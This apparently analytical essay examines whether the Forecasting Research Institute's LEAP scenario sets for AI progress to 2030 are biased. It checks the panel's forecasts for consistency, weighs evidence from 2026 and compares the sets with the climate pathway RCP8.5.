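In the February 2026 round, the median expert forecast US growth in 2030 of 2.3% under slow progress, 3.0% under moderate and 4.0% under rapid. The median probabilities were 23.7%, 50.2% and 20.0%, which add up to 93.9% because medians needn't sum to 100%. Together they imply growth of

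(0.237 × 2.3 + 0.502 × 3.0 + 0.200 × 4.0) / 0.939 = 3.0%,

but the experts' overall forecast was only 2.7%.

A set with no scenario for stagnation could produce such a gap. Respondents would count stagnation towards "slow" when they gave probabilities, but picture the more capable AI in the description when they forecast growth. However, growth in the slow scenario would have to be 1.0% instead of 2.3% to close the gap completely, and it is hard to see why a lack of progress in AI would lower growth that much. Combining medians may explain most of the difference. Researchers with the individual answers can avoid that problem by doing the calculation for each respondent.

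#### The ranking against past technologies

The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale on which LEAP's panel compared AI with past technologies. It puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave AI a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9 by 2040. This fits the 23% chance the experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, since someone who expects AI to surpass people at most things in 2030 would presumably expect enormous effects ten years later.

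The public's answers fit less well. They gave rapid progress a 26% probability but an impact of level 9 or above only 22%, as if AI could outdo the best human professionals and still probably matter less than the printing press. Some people may have believed this, because laws or slow-moving firms could prevent AI's use. Others may have predicted votes in one question and given their own beliefs in the other. Or offering three scenarios may have raised the probability people gave to an unlikely one towards a third. The averages can't separate these explanations, but a version with an extra slow-progress scenario could test the last one.

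The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the ranking in the spring of 2026. Experts now gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%.

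The scenario answers had shown no such rise by February. The middle half of the experts gave rapid progress a 10% to 30% chance, the same range as the summer before. Answers to the scenario question may respond poorly to new evidence, but the ranking also extends ten years further ahead, FRI repeated it two months later, and the February survey used a different scenario question from the original. These differences are enough to explain the mismatch even if the scenario set is not biased.

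#### When will rapid progress arrive?

Experts in the spring round also estimated when the rapid scenario would arrive. These estimates are a better check because they concern the same description. If the experts' 20% for 2030 is an ordinary probability, the typical expert should also give about a 20% chance that the scenario arrives before 2031.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the round gives dates for AGI but none for the rapid scenario. AGI can serve as a substitute, although an imperfect one. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two gives

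0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039.

The rapid scenario is at least as demanding in most respects. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it elsewhere as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Yet the median expert gave it the same 20% probability by a date nine years earlier, 2030.

The scenario question seems to have produced faster forecasts than one that let people name any year, as Bouchard expected. But the best-match rule would also raise the scenario figure, because near misses count as "rapid". The AGI definition is stricter in one respect, since one non-physical occupation that is hard to automate can delay when it is met. Partition dependence alone could account for 10 of the 20 points if *λ* were 0.3.

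To decide between these explanations, FRI could ask the same people how likely AI is to literally reach the rapid scenario by the end of 2030, then compare that probability with their arrival dates and best-match answers. If the probability didn't fit the dates, that would suggest the question format caused the difference. If those two agreed and only the best-match figure was higher, the rule for choosing the closest scenario would explain the difference.

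A mismatch between the scenario answers and answers to another question is generally good evidence of a biased set only if the same people answered both questions about the same event and date. The evidence is stronger if the mismatch changes when the researchers change the scenario options. Answers to questions about impact, or about one ability, can differ from the scenario answers for sound reasons.

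A narrower question can still show how people treated a bundled scenario. LEAP's second round listed seven weaknesses of AI, including poor performance in the physical world, and asked what share of the panel would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030. According to Murphy and colleagues, panellists had suggested the weaknesses in the previous round, so FRI relied less on its own ideas about what might hold AI back. Someone who expects 80% of the panel to call robotics a serious weakness, but expects 40% to choose the rapid scenario, probably gives robots little weight when judging the scenario as a whole.

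### The slow scenario and the evidence from 2026

Researchers can also test a scenario set against events. Later evidence can show which parts of the slow scenario were as close to the AI of 2025 as Tereick thought, if that evidence meets LEAP's conditions on cost and reliability.

The software claim was that AI could do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. This requires dependable work on those jobs. METR's February 2026 estimate of 12 hours at a 50% success rate does not establish this, because an AI that finishes every job half the time is less reliable than a professional on all of them. At an 80% success rate, METR's best result in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, and clients may well expect more than 80%. Cost is less of an obstacle, because a day of an experienced freelancer's pay buys a lot of computing.

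METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. The Remote Labor Index, a test by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used real freelance projects and judged whether a client would accept the result. In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is a poor guide to the much more capable systems of late 2026, and many of the projects involved design or video instead of software. Still, the result shows why a long time horizon on benchmark tasks isn't enough to judge a claim about freelance jobs.

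For music, the scenario requires a three-minute song as good as a major-label release. The streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played music to 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025, and 97% couldn't tell which tracks AI had made. This is strong evidence that AI music can sound professional, though it isn't quite a test of equal quality. People who make songs with AI can also generate several and keep the best, which hides the failures that matter for reliability.

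The claim about literature reviews may have been close to true before LEAP began. In a study first released in November 2024, Akari Asai and colleagues tested their AI system, which searched a database of papers to answer research questions. Experts preferred its answers to those written by other experts 70% of the time. Without that system, the underlying model invented citations in 78% to 90% of cases. The answers were also much shorter than a full review, so the study supports only part of the claim.

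Household robots are the hardest part to judge. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, but a person controlled it remotely when it loaded a dishwasher for the *Wall Street Journal*. In January 2026, its competitor Figure released a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher by itself in about four minutes. The slow scenario allows slow work and occasional help, so the video is relevant. But the video is Figure's own demonstration in one kitchen and doesn't show how often the robot fails or whether it can work in a customer's home.

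The driving scenario differs because it contains both an improvement and a limit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, opened motorway trips to the public in parts of California and Arizona in November 2025, an advance on that summer's service. Its taxis still operated only in selected areas, as the scenario describes. The improvement can come true early, but the limit can only be confirmed in 2030.

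This evidence best supports Tereick's view for songs and literature reviews. Whether the software claim holds depends on how strictly one reads the reliability condition. Bouchard's complaint remains strongest for household robots.

### What an early arrival can prove

Even if AI reaches every part of the slow scenario by 2027, that wouldn't show that the set was biased when FRI wrote it, because FRI can be judged only on what informed people could have known in 2025.

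AI should usually overtake the slowest scenario in a balanced set. In the repaired set from the invented pilot, informed people gave only a 12% chance that AI would still fall short of the slowest scenario in 2030. That scenario had AI doing 5-hour tasks, and AI could already do 4-hour tasks. If task length doubled every seven months, AI would reach 5 hours in about ten weeks.

Progress beyond the fastest scenario would be more revealing. Suppose that the chance of this is 12% for a balanced set and 40% for one whose range is too slow. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then put the chance that the set was too slow at

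0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12) = 77%.

This is considerable evidence, but a balanced set would produce the same result about one time in eight. Several sets written in the same year would not provide much more evidence, because the same surge in AI progress would affect them all.

Experts may also have made the same mistake as the authors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts and superforecasters tend to forecast similar levels of progress, so a development that surprises one group may well surprise the other. If a development arrives early and the authors' critics were equally surprised, both sides made the same forecasting error, and the early arrival is weak evidence about whether the set favoured one side of the argument.

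AI progress can also speed up after a scenario set is written. In November 2026, METR concluded that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the estimate is based on scores on well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to check how much development sped up. A scenario author in 2025 could have considered such an acceleration, which *AI 2027* had described, without being sure that it would happen.

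The choice of events can also introduce bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked people to forecast one year of progress, partly to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". One-year forecasts are useful because researchers can learn from them without waiting until 2030. But someone testing a broad scenario set should choose measures for robots and writing as well as AI research, before knowing the results.

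### Changing the scenarios between rounds

Once AI has passed the slowest scenario, authors have a good reason to rewrite it. But if the answers then change, the cause may be either the new text or new opinions.

A survey should therefore use both the old and new versions for at least one round. Suppose that the slow scenario received 28% last year. This year, half the panel sees the old version and gives it 24%, and the other half sees a new version and gives it 33%. The share for the old version fell by 4 points, and the new wording added 9. Reporting only the new version would wrongly suggest that the panel had become more sceptical.

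With 140 people in each half and a standard deviation of 25, the estimate of 9 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so two or three rounds of overlap would be better than one. Comparing only people who answered in both years also helps, as FRI did with the technology ranking. The panel's make-up can change too. FRI described its experts as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists in the first round, and 30% and 20% in the second. FRI plans to reweight the answers to its question about AI's weaknesses if the mix changes significantly.

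A new slow scenario would also affect questions that use it as a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that the median expert put the risk by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. If FRI replaced the slow scenario with a standstill, the gaps in risk and life expectancy might both grow, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

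Authors can avoid some suspicion by deciding in advance when they will revise the scenario set. For example, they might commit to replacing the slowest scenario once independent tests show that AI can already do most of what it describes. Otherwise, critics can reasonably ask whether the authors changed the set because they disliked its results.

### The climate pathway called "business as usual"

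In 2011, climate researchers published four Representative Concentration Pathways, possible futures for greenhouse gases that different climate models could share. Researchers have argued for years over the highest, RCP8.5, which is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy trapped in 2100. The designers wanted the set to cover the range of published research. They gave the pathways no probabilities and warned readers not to treat them as forecasts.

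RCP8.5 lay near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy and assumed a large population and heavy coal use. Its developers still called it a "business as usual" case. Many later studies used the same phrase, and a pathway chosen for the top of the range came to look like what would happen without new action.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should not present the RCP8.5 scenario as the most likely future, though they accepted that some might want to study it. They wrote that it implied almost 5°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with about 3°C under policies then in force, and generally required a fivefold increase in coal use.

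Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the actual total, and considered it a good match for emissions up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the close match depended on emissions from land use, which hid that actual fossil-fuel emissions were below the pathway's. LEAP's bundles could similarly fit well overall while one of their parts did not.

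A very high pathway also has scientific uses. Strong warming stands out from natural variation in a climate model, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost could raise greenhouse gas levels further than human emissions alone would. These uses justify keeping an extreme scenario in the set, but they don't justify the label.

Later events don't prove that RCP8.5 was a biased choice in 2011. Coal use had grown quickly in the previous decade, and much of the fall in the cost of solar power was still to come. By 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered such high emissions unlikely. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the latest scenario set, for the next generation of climate models, with lower emissions at the high end. They judged the old high end implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. They also gave the pathways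 plainer names, such as High, Medium and Low.

An earlier revision shows why overlap matters even when a label stays almost the same. RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, kept the target of 8.5 watts per square metre but used a different mix of gases. New climate models then projected more warming than the old ones. In 2020 Klaus Wyser and colleagues ran one of the new models with the old greenhouse gas concentrations. They found that at least half of that model's extra warming at the end of the century came from the change of scenario rather than from the new model.
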